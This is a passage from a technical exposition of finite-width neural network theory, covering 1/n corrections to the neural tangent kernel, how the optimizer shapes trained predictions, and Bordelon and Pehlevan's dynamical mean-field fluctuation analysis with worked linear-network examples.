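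Roberts and Yaida work out how the output and its derivatives vary between untrained networks. They then solve gradient descent in terms of these starting values, so averaging over the starting values gives an average over trained networks.

### Why a wide network is nearly Gaussian

A neuron's preactivation, z, is the weighted sum that enters it, before the nonlinearity acts. Suppose we fix all the weights up to layer ℓ and feed in a single input. The preactivations of the next layer are then sums of Gaussian weights with known coefficients. They are exactly Gaussian, independent of each other, and all have the same variance

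$$\hat G=\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)^2 .$$

C_W is the variance of the weights, which was one in the earlier examples.

If we now draw the earlier weights at random too, Ĝ becomes an average of n random terms. It differs between networks, with a variance of order 1/n that we can write as V/n. A preactivation in a random network is therefore a Gaussian variable whose variance is itself slightly uncertain. If K is the average of Ĝ, then

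$$\mathbb E[z^2]=K,\qquad \mathbb E[z^4]=3\,\mathbb E[\hat G^2]=3K^2+\frac{3V}{n}.$$

A Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3K², so the term 3V/n measures how far the preactivation is from being Gaussian. V also describes the dependence between two neurons in the same layer. Their preactivations are uncorrelated, but the squares have covariance V/n because both neurons share the same Ĝ. Both effects vanish at infinite width.

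The general measure of such departures is the joint cumulant. For two variables it is the covariance. For more variables it is the average of their product minus the part that smaller groups of them already explain. For four variables whose odd averages vanish, it is

$$\mathbb E^c[X_1,X_2,X_3,X_4]=\mathbb E[X_1X_2X_3X_4]-\mathbb E[X_1X_2]\mathbb E[X_3X_4]-\mathbb E[X_1X_3]\mathbb E[X_2X_4]-\mathbb E[X_1X_4]\mathbb E[X_2X_3].$$

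Joint cumulants of more than two variables are zero when the variables are jointly Gaussian. In a wide network of fixed depth, the cumulant of four preactivations is of order 1/n and the cumulant of six is of order 1/n², so a calculation at order 1/n needs no cumulants beyond the fourth. Kim cites Hanin, among others, for these orders. Hanin calls the cumulants a perturbatively solvable hierarchy, meaning that, to leading order, the cumulants in one layer depend only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the layer before.

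### Eleven tensors

Following training to order 1/n requires the statistics of the NTK and its differentials as well as those of the output. With H(x) again standing for the matrix of second derivatives of f(x), the dNTK is

$$d\Theta(x_0;x_1,x_2)=\nabla f(x_1)^\top H(x_0)\,\nabla f(x_2).$$

There are two ddNTKs. One multiplies the third derivatives of f(x₀) by three gradients, and the other is

$$dd_{II}\Theta(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\nabla f(x_3)^\top H(x_1)H(x_2)\,\nabla f(x_4).$$

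The kernels O₃ and O₄ of the neural tangent hierarchy are sums of dNTKs and of ddNTKs respectively.

The statistics needed at order 1/n are small shifts in the average K and the average Θ, plus eleven functions of four inputs, which Roberts and Yaida call tensors and label with letters. The two-vector linear network of the previous section is simple enough that all eleven can be calculated by hand. Here it has several outputs, fᵢ = vᵢ·u/√n, and all entries of u and the vᵢ are independent standard normal variables.

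| Tensors | What they describe, after division by n | Values in the linear network |
|---|---|---|
| V | Joint cumulant of four outputs | 2 |
| A, B | Covariance of two NTK entries | 2, 1 |
| D, F | Joint cumulant of two outputs and an NTK entry | 2, 1 |
| P, Q | Covariance of the dNTK and an output | 0, 1 |
| R | Average of the ddNTK with a third derivative | 0 |
| S, T, U | Average of the ddNTK with two second derivatives | 1, 1, 0 |

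Most rows have more than one letter because a network's outputs can be paired in more than one way. For outputs i and j, the NTK is Θᵢⱼ = ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ, which equals vᵢ·vⱼ/n, plus |u|²/n when i = j. The entries Θ₁₁ and Θ₂₂ both contain |u|²/n, whose variance is 2/n, so A = 2. The mixed entry Θ₁₂ = v₁·v₂/n has variance 1/n, so B = 1. For a network with one output, only A + 2B matters, and the variance of the kernel is (A + 2B)/n = 4/n.

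The last row agrees with the previous section. In this network H² is the identity matrix divided by n, so the second ddNTK equals Θ/n. Its average is 2/n, which is also (S + T + U)/n. When the other ddNTK is zero, O₄ is four times this one, which gives the value 4Θ/n = 8/n found earlier.

### How one layer passes its statistics to the next

Deeper networks with a nonlinearity need a recursion that computes each layer's tensors from those of the layer below. The recursion for V illustrates how the others work.

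Write Ĝ of layer ℓ+1 as C_W times the average of σ(zⱼ)² over the n neurons of layer ℓ. This average fluctuates for two reasons. Each neuron has its own random preactivation, so even independent neurons would give a variance of order 1/n. The neurons also share the variance Ĝ of their own layer. If that happens to be larger than usual, all the σ(zⱼ)² tend to shift together, by an amount proportional to the derivative of their average with respect to K. Adding the two contributions gives

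$$V^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\Big(\langle\sigma^4\rangle-\langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\Big)+\chi_\parallel^2\,V^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\parallel=C_W\frac{d\langle\sigma^2\rangle}{dK},$$

where the angle brackets are averages over a Gaussian z with variance K. The first layer acts directly on the fixed input, so V⁽¹⁾ = 0.

For ReLU, C_W = 2 keeps K the same in every layer. The averages are then ⟨σ²⟩ = K/2 and ⟨σ⁴⟩ = 3K²/2, so each layer after the first adds 5K² to V. Since χ∥ = 1, these contributions add up to V = 5(ℓ − 1)K². In the fifth layer of a network with 100 neurons per layer, V/n is 0.2K², and the fourth moment of a preactivation is 3.6K² instead of 3K². The departure from a Gaussian grows with the ratio of depth to width.

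The other recursions have the same structure. For the tensor U, with a single input, Roberts and Yaida find

$$U^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\big\langle(\sigma'')^2(\sigma')^2\big\rangle\Theta^3+\big(C_W\langle(\sigma')^2\rangle\big)^2U^{(\ell)}.$$

Again there is a new contribution from the current layer and an inherited one. U is the simplest case, because the recursions for R, S and T also contain other tensors. T, for example, depends on F and Q from the layer below, so one has to solve the recursions in the right order.

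At critical initialization, in a tanh network that trains only its weights, R/n is about −ℓ/(12n) and S/n is about +ℓ/(12n) in units of Θ³/K, where ℓ is the layer. In the same units, U/n is only 1/(2ℓn). In deep networks, the ddNTKs therefore contribute mainly through the tensors that accumulate from layer to layer, such as R and S.

### One step of gradient descent

The next task is to see how these starting quantities enter training. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η Σ_α ε_α ∇f(x_α), where ε_α = f_α − y_α is the current error on training input α. Expanding the output in this displacement gives

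$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\sum_\alpha\Theta\,\epsilon_\alpha+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}d\Theta\,\epsilon_\alpha\epsilon_\beta-\frac{\eta^3}{6}\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}dd_{I}\Theta\,\epsilon_\alpha\epsilon_\beta\epsilon_\gamma+O(\eta^4).$$

In each term, x is the first argument of the kernel and the training inputs are the others. Here dd_IΘ denotes the first ddNTK. As before, the η⁴ term is of order 1/n² and drops out.

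The kernels on the right-hand side also need update rules, but with fewer terms. The update of Θ includes terms up to η², which contain the dNTK and both ddNTKs. The update of the dNTK needs only the term linear in η, which contains the ddNTKs. The ddNTKs, like O₄, keep their starting values.

With one output and one training example, the linear network shows the pattern exactly:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t-\eta\Theta_t\epsilon_t+\frac{\eta^2}{n}f_t\epsilon_t^2,\qquad \Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t-\frac{4\eta}{n}f_t\epsilon_t+\frac{\eta^2}{n}\Theta_t\epsilon_t^2 .$$

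The dNTK is 2f/n, which gives the last term of the first equation. There is no cubic term because no third derivative of the output along a gradient step contributes.

Roberts and Yaida solve the general equations by splitting the output into two parts. One part trains with the network's own starting kernel held constant, as in the lazy solution. The other collects all the effects of the dNTK and the ddNTKs. As in Dyer and Gur-Ari's calculation, the errors of the constant-kernel solution are accurate enough for this second part. Those errors are sums of powers (1 − ηλ)^t, where λ is an eigenvalue of the starting kernel, so the remaining sums over time steps are geometric series. A product of two errors, for instance, gives

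$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t=\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j-\eta\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

The learning rate must be small enough for the constant-kernel solution to converge.

### The trained prediction

After training has finished, the output on any input x is the kernel prediction plus a term from the dNTK and a term from the ddNTKs:

$$f_\infty(x)=f(x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}\epsilon+\sum_{A,B}[d\Theta]_\perp Z\,\epsilon\epsilon+\sum_{IA,IB,IIA,IIB}[dd\Theta]_\perp Z\,\epsilon\epsilon\epsilon+O\Big(\frac1{n^2}\Big).$$

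All quantities on the right have their values before training, ε now means the starting errors f(X) − y on the training set X, and the products run over training inputs. The book calls the six arrays Z algorithm projectors. They combine the starting errors with the dNTK and the two ddNTKs in a way that depends on the optimizer. Each of these three kernels has two projectors, because the new input x can occupy either a slot with a first derivative or a slot with a higher derivative.

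The bracket with the subscript ⊥ removes whatever kernel regression would predict from the training inputs:

$$[T]_\perp(x)=T(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\,T(X).$$

This difference is zero on the training inputs, so the corrections change only the network's predictions on new inputs.

The fluctuations of the NTK sit inside the second term of the formula, because Θ is the starting kernel of one particular network. Writing it as its average Θ̄ plus a random deviation Δ gives

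$$\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}=\bar\Theta(x,X)\bar\Theta^{-1}+[\Delta]_\perp\bar\Theta^{-1}-[\Delta]_\perp\bar\Theta^{-1}\Delta\,\bar\Theta^{-1}+\dots$$

The brackets now use the average kernel. Averaging the prediction over random initializations removes the term linear in Δ, and the quadratic term contributes the tensors A and B. The dNTK contributes P and Q through its covariance with the initial output, and the averages of the ddNTKs contribute R, S, T and U. V, D and F affect how much predictions vary between networks.

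These contributions depend differently on the training targets. Kernel regression is linear in the targets, so doubling every target y doubles the average prediction. The terms with A, B, P and Q keep this property, because the random starting output has average zero and cancels the part of the dNTK term that is quadratic in y. The ddNTK terms contain three factors of the error, so they add a cubic dependence on y. At this order, therefore, only the ddNTKs can make the average prediction nonlinear in the targets.

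### Why the optimizer matters

At infinite width, the trained prediction is the same whether the optimizer takes one large step or a thousand small ones. Because the kernel is constant, the total change in the prediction on any input x is −Θ(x,X)a, where a is the sum of the errors the optimizer acted on, weighted by the step sizes. Fitting the training data requires Θa = ε, where ε is the initial training error. This equation has only one solution when Θ has no zero eigenvalue, so a doesn't depend on the steps taken.

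When the kernel changes during training, the effect of each error on the network's output depends on the kernel at that time. Correcting an error early therefore changes the prediction on a new input differently from correcting it late. Fitting the training data still determines the total change on the training inputs, but no longer determines the change on other inputs.

Roberts and Yaida compare gradient descent with a two-step method that would be impractical for large training sets. Its first step multiplies the errors by the inverse of the network's own starting kernel, which leaves a training error of order 1/n. The second step removes what remains, down to order 1/n². For a single training example with kernel value λ, the two dNTK projectors reduce to simple numbers:

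| Algorithm | Z_A | Z_B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0 | 1/(2λ²) |
| Gradient descent with learning rate η | (1 − ηλ)/((2 − ηλ)λ²) | 1/(2λ²) |
| Gradient flow | 1/(2λ²) | 1/(2λ²) |

Z_B is the same in every row, so the differences come from Z_A, which multiplies the dNTK that has x in a first-derivative slot. At ηλ = 1, gradient descent with a constant kernel reaches the target in one step, and its Z_A is zero, as in the two-step method. As the learning rate decreases, Z_A rises toward its gradient-flow value.

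The effect appears in a linear network with two input coordinates, whose output is f(x) = v·(x₁u₁ + x₂u₂)/√n. The network is trained on one example, the input (1, 0) with target y, and tested on (0, 1). The starting weights satisfy |u₁|² = |v|² = n and u₁·v = 0, so the output on the training input starts at zero and the kernel there is λ = 2. Let f₂ be the starting output on the test input, and let r = u₁·u₂/n be the kernel between the two inputs.

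With a learning rate of ½, one step of gradient descent fits the example exactly, and the prediction for the test input becomes f₂ + ry/2. This is also the kernel prediction. Gradient flow fits the example exactly too, but it gives

$$f_2\cosh s+r\sqrt n\,\sinh s,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sinh 2s=\frac{y}{\sqrt n}.$$

For n = 100, y = 10, f₂ = 1 and r = 0.1, the network trained with the single step predicts 1.5 and the network trained by gradient flow predicts 1.554. Both started from the same weights and have zero training error.

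Expanding the gradient-flow result to order 1/n reproduces the general formula. The difference from the kernel prediction is f₂y²/(8n) − ry³/(16n). The first term is the product of the dNTK (here f₂/n), Z_A = 1/8, and two factors of the error. The second comes from the ddNTK and is cubic in the target. Together they give 1.5625, close to the exact 1.554 even though y²/n is as large as one.

When learning rates differ between parameters, Roberts and Yaida include these fixed rates in the definition of the NTK, so changing them changes the kernel and therefore the prediction, even at infinite width.

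### Diagrams for the statistics

The recursions behind this result take pages of algebra, and the book leaves out one required quantity, the order-1/n shift in the average NTK. Roberts and Yaida expected this shift to be negligible for networks of any real depth if the learning rates are suitably adjusted. At ICML 2026, Guillen and colleagues presented a set of Feynman diagrams that shorten such derivations to a few lines and give the missing formula.

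Unlike the diagrams Dyer and Gur-Ari used to find the power of 1/n, these also give the coefficient. Solid lines stand for preactivations and dotted lines for NTK fluctuations. Rules determine how lines may join, which power of 1/n each junction carries and which Gaussian average each blob represents. To find a cumulant, one draws every diagram with the required external lines at the chosen order, translates each into a formula and adds the results.

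The recursion for F, which describes how two outputs vary together with the NTK, needs only two diagrams. In one of them, both pairs of lines end on the same neuron of the layer below. In the other they end on two different neurons, which an F from that layer connects. For a single input and no biases this gives

$$F^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\big\langle\sigma^2(\sigma')^2\big\rangle\Theta^{(\ell)}+\chi_\parallel^2F^{(\ell)},$$

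which has the same two sources as the recursion for V. In the two-layer linear network, F starts at zero and the other factors are all one, so F = 1, as in the table above.

Guillen and colleagues prove that their rules reproduce the recursions for the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTKs at order 1/n, and that adding junctions with more lines extends the method to every order. For the average NTK, the rules produce five diagrams. Two carry forward the shifts in the average K and the average Θ from the layer below. The other three contain V, D and F. V appears because averaging a nonlinear function over a slightly non-Gaussian variable changes the result. D and F appear because the NTK of the layer below is correlated with its preactivations, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages.

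For a suitable choice of C_W, signals in infinitely wide networks don't grow or decay exponentially with depth. Guillen and colleagues use the diagrams to prove that the same choice also prevents exponential growth or decay in all the joint cumulants that involve the NTK. They checked this on ReLU networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to 30 layers, averaging over 1,000 random initializations. At C_W = 2 the average NTK grew linearly with depth, while it grew exponentially at larger values and shrank exponentially at smaller ones.

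### Tests of the calculation

For several different inputs, the recursions have to be solved numerically because their Gaussian averages involve up to four preactivations at once. Guillen and colleagues reduced most of these averages to integrals over fewer variables and wrote a program that works for any suitable nonlinearity.

They then compared the results with the fourth layer of random GeLU networks, estimating the average product of two preactivations from a million sampled networks and the average NTK from 100,000. For entries with two different inputs, the infinite-width values were visibly off at small widths. With the 1/n correction, theory and samples agreed closely from a width of about 20 upward. That is surprisingly small for a large-width expansion, although four layers is not very deep.

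This experiment checks statistics at initialization. It does not directly test trained predictions, whose corrections also depend on the inverse of the kernel and the size of the targets.

Roberts and Yaida report that they checked all their formulas numerically, but they kept the plots in private notebooks because they thought readers learn little from a plot of two overlapping curves. Without those plots, readers cannot tell for which widths, depths and datasets the formula for the trained network's prediction is accurate.

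Their argument that the first correction should suffice has two parts. First, the order-1/n correction adds feature learning and dependence on the optimizer, which are missing at infinite width, while higher orders only refine these effects. Second, they expect the refinements to be small because most practical networks are much wider than they are deep. The derivation supports the first part. The second needs more than a small ratio of depth to width, because the expansion for the previous section's linear network, which has only two layers, fails once y² exceeds n.

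Other experiments cover parts of the path from random weights to trained predictions. Dyer and Gur-Ari's training runs support the equations for a moving kernel, but they used measured kernels instead of calculated statistics. Kim tested how kernel fluctuations affect predictions after training, in networks whose hidden layers stay at their random starting values. Only the output weights train, so the dNTK and ddNTK terms are absent. A penalty on large weights adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue of the kernel.

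With one training example, the average training error in this model is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma^2y^2}{(G+\gamma)^2}\Big(1+\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(k)}{(G+\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

where k is the random kernel value and G is its average. The second term in the bracket is of order 1/n. Its factor of 1/(G + γ)² shows how a small eigenvalue can amplify a small fluctuation in the kernel.

When the penalty was large enough, adding this kind of correction removed the leading 1/n discrepancy between theory and simulation. For new inputs, the correction also needs the covariance between the kernel among training inputs and the kernel that links them to the new input. When Kim left this covariance out as a test, the predicted test error was wrong, although the training error was unchanged. The corrected formula also lost accuracy when the relative fluctuation, Δ multiplied by the inverse of the average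 kernel plus γ, was not small, so width alone did not determine whether the order-1/n prediction was reliable.

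## Expanding around the limit in which features are learned

In the expansions of the last two sections, feature learning is only a correction of order 1/n, even if it accounts for most of what makes training work. Widening a network under neural tangent scaling therefore reduces both feature learning and the random differences between initializations. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, this is why wider networks sometimes perform better and sometimes worse. Under mean-field scaling, feature learning persists as the network widens, and in experiments wide networks outperform narrow ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore expand around the mean-field limit, where the 1/n terms mostly describe the harm from finite width.

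### Keeping feature learning at infinite width

Mean-field scaling changes only the learning rate and the factor on the network's last sum, so the hidden layers keep their factor of 1/√n. At the start of training, the hidden preactivations change at a speed proportional to γ and independent of width.

Several groups studied this limit in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks in 2021 by asking which powers of n in the starting weights and learning rates give a usable infinite-width limit. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, summarizes their conditions. Hidden signals must stay of order one, the output must change by a finite amount in a finite number of steps, and every hidden layer must receive the largest update that keeps training stable. Only one scaling, μP, satisfies these conditions together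 with a condition on the starting output weights.

The two-layer linear network shows what this limit contains. Its output is now f = u·v/(γn). If we include the learning rate in the kernel, Θ is again (|u|² + |v|²)/n, and gradient flow on one example with target y gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\Theta\,(y-f),\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt}=4\gamma^2f\,(y-f).$$

These are the equations of the earlier example with γ² in place of 1/n. The conserved quantity is now Θ² − 4γ²f², and at infinite width it equals 4, so

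$$\Theta=2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2f^2},\qquad \frac{df}{dt}=2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2f^2}\;(y-f).$$

In terms of the error Δ = y − f, the last equation is dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ²(y − Δ)²) Δ. The main text of Bordelon and Pehlevan's paper omits the minus sign, without which the error would grow.

The final kernel is 2√(1 + γ²y²). The kernel expansion gives this kind of square root only when its whole series in y²/n is summed. The earlier network with n = 100 and y = 30, for which that series diverged, corresponds to γ = 3 and a target of 1. The infinite-width formula gives this network's exact final kernel, 2√10 ≈ 6.32, without any correction.

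A finite network can therefore belong to two sequences of increasingly wide networks. If the target stays at 30 while n grows, the networks become lazy and the kernel tends to 2. If γ stays at 3, the kernel tends to 6.32. For a target of 1 at n = 100, γ is 0.1 and the two limiting kernels differ by about half a percent. Here the kernel limit is the better starting point because it has a closed-form solution for any dataset.

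### A distribution that sharpens with width

For nonlinear networks, the corresponding equations come from dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method physicists developed for disordered magnets. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived them for deep networks in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022).

The simplest case has one hidden layer and one training input of length one. Let h be a neuron's preactivation and a its output weight, both of which start as independent standard normal variables. Gradient flow under mean-field scaling gives

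$$h(t)=h(0)+\gamma\int_0^t(y-f)\,a\,\sigma'(h)\,ds,\qquad a(t)=a(0)+\gamma\int_0^t(y-f)\,\sigma(h)\,ds .$$

In these equations, neurons influence each other only through the output f, which is an average over all of them. Given the history of f, each neuron evolves independently from its random initialization.

At infinite width, averages over neurons become expected values over the random start:

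$$f=\frac1\gamma\big\langle a\,\sigma(h)\big\rangle,\qquad \Theta=\big\langle\sigma(h)^2+a^2\sigma'(h)^2\big\rangle .$$

The equations are usually solved by guessing the history of f, for example from the lazy solution, and following a large sample of random neurons through training under that guess. Averaging over these neurons gives a new history, and the procedure is repeated until the history stops changing. Deep networks need more averages, because each layer has one kernel for its activations and another for its gradients, and both depend on two training times. The equations also contain response functions, because backpropagation reuses each weight matrix from the forward pass.

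At finite width, f and Θ are averages over n random neurons instead of expected values. Let q be a list of all the outputs and kernels at all training times. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that its distribution over random initializations has the form

$$p(q)\propto e^{\,nS(q)},$$

where the function S, called the action, does not grow with n. The list q∞ that maximizes S solves the infinite-width equations.

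We can compute S explicitly for the starting kernel of the two-layer linear network. Θ is a sum of 2n squared standard normal variables divided by n, so its density is

$$p(\Theta)\propto\frac1\Theta\,e^{\,n(\ln\Theta-\Theta/2)}.$$

Here S(Θ) = ln Θ − Θ/2, which is largest at Θ = 2. At Θ = 2.5, the exponential factor is 7% of its peak value for n = 100 and about 2 × 10⁻¹² of its peak value for n = 1,000. Almost every initialization of a wide network therefore gives nearly the same kernel.

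### The propagator

Near its maximum, S is approximately a downward parabola, so q is approximately Gaussian. Its covariance is −1/n times the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of S at the maximum. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this covariance, without the factor 1/n, the propagator. In the example, S″(2) = −1/4, so the variance of the starting kernel is 4/n, which is exact and agrees with (A + 2B)/n from the previous section. Typical deviations from the infinite-width limit are therefore of order 1/√n.

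For quantities that change during training, the propagator has a useful factored form. Suppose the outputs and kernels of a particular network differ from their infinite-width values by a small amount δq. There are two reasons for the difference. The network has only n neurons, so its averages contain a sampling error ε, which would exist even if every neuron followed the infinite-width process. The neurons also respond to the actual outputs and kernels, which already differ from q∞. If the matrix J describes this response, then

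$$\delta q=J\,\delta q+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta q=D^{-1}\varepsilon\quad\text{with}\quad D=I-J .$$

The sampling error has covariance κ/n, where κ is the covariance of a single neuron's contributions. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q)\approx\frac1n\,D^{-1}\kappa\,(D^{-1})^{\top}.$$

κ describes where the noise comes from, and D⁻¹ describes how training passes it on from layer to layer and from one time to the next.

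For one hidden layer and one training example, the response works in both directions between the output and the kernel:

$$\frac{d\,\delta f}{dt}=-\Theta\,\delta f+(y-f)\,\delta\Theta,\qquad \delta\Theta(t)=\varepsilon(t)-\int_0^tR(t,s)\,\delta f(s)\,ds .$$

R(t,s) is how much an additional error at time s increases the kernel at time t. A larger kernel speeds up learning, which reduces the remaining error and therefore the later growth of the kernel. Earlier work discussed an expansion around the DMFT solution but left out the effect of output fluctuations on the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the equations for rich training do not close without this effect.

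The calculation applies at any fixed γ, so only the width has to be large. It meets the standards of rigor in physics but is not a mathematical proof. For deep networks with many training examples, the matrix D also becomes too large to invert.

### A check in the lazy limit

As γ goes to zero, R vanishes and the kernel error stays constant. A practical detail needs attention here. The untrained output has a standard deviation of 1/(γ√n), which diverges as γ goes to zero, so Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract each network's starting output. With Θ = λ and f = y(1 − e^(−λt)), the output equation then gives

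$$\delta f(t)=\delta\Theta\;y\,t\,e^{-\lambda t},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,f(t)=\frac{\kappa\,y^2t^2e^{-2\lambda t}}{n}.$$

The fluctuation is zero at the start, when no network has learned anything, and at the end, when every network fits the example. It is largest at t = 1/λ.

In the two-layer linear network, κ = 4 and λ = 2. For n = 100 and y = 1, the standard deviation of the error peaks at t = 0.5 with a value of 0.2 × 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.037. The mean error at that time is e⁻¹ = 0.37, so a typical network's error is about 10% above or below the mean.

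With several training examples, the kernel error also mixes the eigenvectors of the infinite-width kernel. The variance along each eigenvector then depends on the gaps between its eigenvalue and the others, as well as on its own eigenvalue. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the general formula on 500 ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons, trained on ten random points with γ = 0.05. The predicted variance matched the simulations, both for each eigenvector and in total.

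### The shift of the mean

The average over many networks also differs from the infinite-width value, because S is not exactly a parabola. If S falls more slowly on one side of its peak than on the other, the average lies toward the slower side. To leading order,

$$\mathbb E[q_i]-q_{\infty,i}\approx\frac1{2n}\sum_{jkl}\frac{\partial^3S}{\partial q_j\,\partial q_k\,\partial q_l}\,C_{ij}\,C_{kl},$$

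where C is the propagator. The shift is of order 1/n, and for the average of many networks it is the main error of the infinite-width theory. In the output equation it comes from the two effects met in the first section, the shift in the average kernel and the scatter of individual kernels around that average.

For a single training example in the lazy limit, let the average kernel be λ + Θ₁/n. The formulas of Bordelon and Pehlevan then give

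$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f)^2\big]\approx y^2e^{-2\lambda t}\Big[1+\frac{2t}{n}\big(\kappa t-\Theta_1\big)\Big].$$

Finite width reduces the squared error only if Θ₁ is positive, and then only until t = Θ₁/κ. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that Θ₁ is usually negative, because signals tend to shrink as they pass through finite layers. In the two-layer linear network, Θ₁ is zero. For n = 100 and t = 0.5, the squared error is 2% above its infinite-width value, with the shift of the mean and the scatter contributing equally to the excess.

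The correction grows as t², so the expansion fails late in training even in this simple case. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest writing the error as y e^(−r) and expanding r instead. Since dr/dt = Θ, kernel fluctuations then enter r linearly. This form also suits their CIFAR-10 networks, where narrower networks learned more slowly even after averaging over initializations.

### Richer training suppresses the fluctuations

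Bordelon and Pehlevan next trained 1,000 tanh networks with 256 hidden neurons on a single example at several values of γ. The squared deviations from the infinite-width theory fell as 1/n, and the predicted variances matched the measured ones closely. At larger γ, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and at a lower value. The variance of the kernel rose briefly and then fell. On a test input, the variance did not return to zero but settled at a lower level when γ was larger.

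This happens even though κ grows with γ. Each neuron's contribution becomes more variable as its weights grow, and the feedback between output and kernel more than compensates. In the two-layer linear network, we can see this without inverting a matrix. Θ² − 4γ²f² is constant in every finite network, not only at infinite width. Each network ends with f = y, so apart from terms of order 1/n,

$$\Theta(\infty)=\sqrt{\Theta(0)^2+4\gamma^2y^2}.$$

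A deviation of the starting kernel therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 + γ²y²) during training. The same network has κ = 4 + 8γ²y² at the end of training. For n = 100 and y = 1 this gives:

| Richness γ | Final kernel at infinite width | Standard deviation without feedback, √(κ/n) | Actual standard deviation | Relative to the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 5% |
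| 3 | 6.32 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1% |

A network whose random initial weights make its kernel grow quickly also fits the target sooner. Its error then disappears, and the kernel stops growing. The target determines most of the final kernel, so the final kernel depends less on the initial weights.

These results support the mean-field limit as a starting point, since its infinite-width theory becomes more accurate where the kernel limit is least accurate. But they come from networks with one hidden layer trained on one example, and they weaken with depth.

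In linear networks of depth 4, theory and simulations show that fluctuations accumulate from layer to layer. Activation kernels become noisier through the forward pass, and gradient kernels become noisier through the backward pass. Stronger feature learning widens the difference in noise between layers and can raise the peak variance of the training error, whereas in two-layer networks it lowers that peak. The squared mean of each kernel still grows faster than its variance, so the relative size of the fluctuations falls as γ increases.

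### Large learning rates

Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the kernel exceeds 2/η. In many real networks this eigenvalue grows toward 2/η and then hovers around it, a behavior known as the edge of stability. The outputs oscillate there, so small differences between networks might grow.

Bordelon and Pehlevan studied this in the two-layer linear network with one example and a target of 1. At infinite width, the network follows the finite-step equations of the previous section, again with γ² in place of 1/n. Under gradient flow the kernel would end at 2√(1 + γ²), so it stays below the stability limit of 2/η if η is less than 1/√(1 + γ²), which is about 0.32 for γ = 3. At larger η, the kernel grows to 2/η and oscillates.

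In networks with 500 hidden neurons, the variance between initializations fell during training on both sides of the threshold, including after the oscillations began. One likely reason is that the learning rate, which all the networks share, then sets the final size of the kernel. At least in this model, the infinite-width equations already contain the edge of stability, so it is not a finite-width effect.

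### Many training examples

The expansion works less well for large datasets. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained two-layer linear networks on P orthogonal inputs of equal length, with targets whose squares sum to one. At infinite width, the vector of P outputs moves straight toward the target vector, and its components in the other P − 1 directions stay at zero. At finite width, each of those components fluctuates with a variance of order 1/n. Together they add a term of order P/n to the squared training error, while the mean along the target shifts only by order 1/n.

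The lazy limit gives a concrete formula. With the starting outputs subtracted, the fluctuation along the target has variance 4t²e^(−4t)/n, and each of the other directions contributes t²e^(−4t)/n. Relative to the infinite-width squared error e^(−4t), the total is

$$\frac{(P+3)\,t^2}{n}.$$

For n = 100 and t = 0.5, this is 1% for one example, 26% for 100 examples and just over 100% for 400. The sum of the squared targets is the same in all three cases.

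Once P is comparable to n, the leading-order prediction no longer matches the simulations, and terms of order (P/n)² and higher become important. The reason is that the network's kernel is a P-by-P matrix. Each entry differs from its infinite-width value by only about 1/√n, but P² such errors together can change the eigenvalues substantially. In the lazy limit with orthogonal inputs, every eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is 2. In a large network with finite P/n, the eigenvalues are spread between

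$$1+\Big(1-\sqrt{P/n}\Big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Big(1+\sqrt{P/n}\Big)^2 .$$

For 100 examples and 10,000 neurons, they lie between 1.81 and 2.21. When P = n, they lie between 1 and 5, however wide the network is.

Richer training also reduced the variance in this experiment, and the leading-order theory stayed accurate for longer. This improvement is partly because the untrained outputs have variance 1/(γ²n), so richer networks start with less noise to remove.

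A network that receives new random inputs at every step obeys the same equations, except that the input dimension replaces P and the error on new inputs replaces the training error. Large datasets and high-dimensional inputs therefore cause the same problem. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest letting the number of examples grow in proportion to the width, which makes P/n part of the limit instead of a correction to it.

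### A family of scalings between the two limits

Neural tangent and mean-field scaling are the two ends of a continuous family. Yaida assigns a separate power of n to each layer's initial weights, each layer's learning rate and the overall learning rate, then keeps Yang and Hu's requirements on the hidden signals and on how fast the output changes. Yaida also requires every layer to contribute equally to the NTK.

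Only one free number s is left, because the output layer need not start with signals of order one. Compared with neural tangent scaling, the variance and learning rate of the output weights are smaller by a factor of nˢ, and the overall learning rate is larger by the same factor. Neural tangent scaling has s = 0 and μP has s = 1. The outputs would grow with n if s were below zero, and the higher differentials of the NTK would grow with n if s were above one.

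Yaida then computes the size of the dNTK and the ddNTKs for networks of depth L. The average product of the dNTK and the output is of order L/n for every s. The average ddNTKs are of order

$$\rho=\frac{L}{n^{1-s}} .$$

For s above zero, the ddNTKs are therefore the main source of feature learning. Yaida writes γ for ρ, but here γ is the richness. Yaida's scaling corresponds to γ = n^(−(1−s)/2), so ρ equals Lγ². This agrees with the two-layer example, in which γ² measures how far the kernel moves.

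Four kinds of infinite network follow, depending on how depth grows with width:

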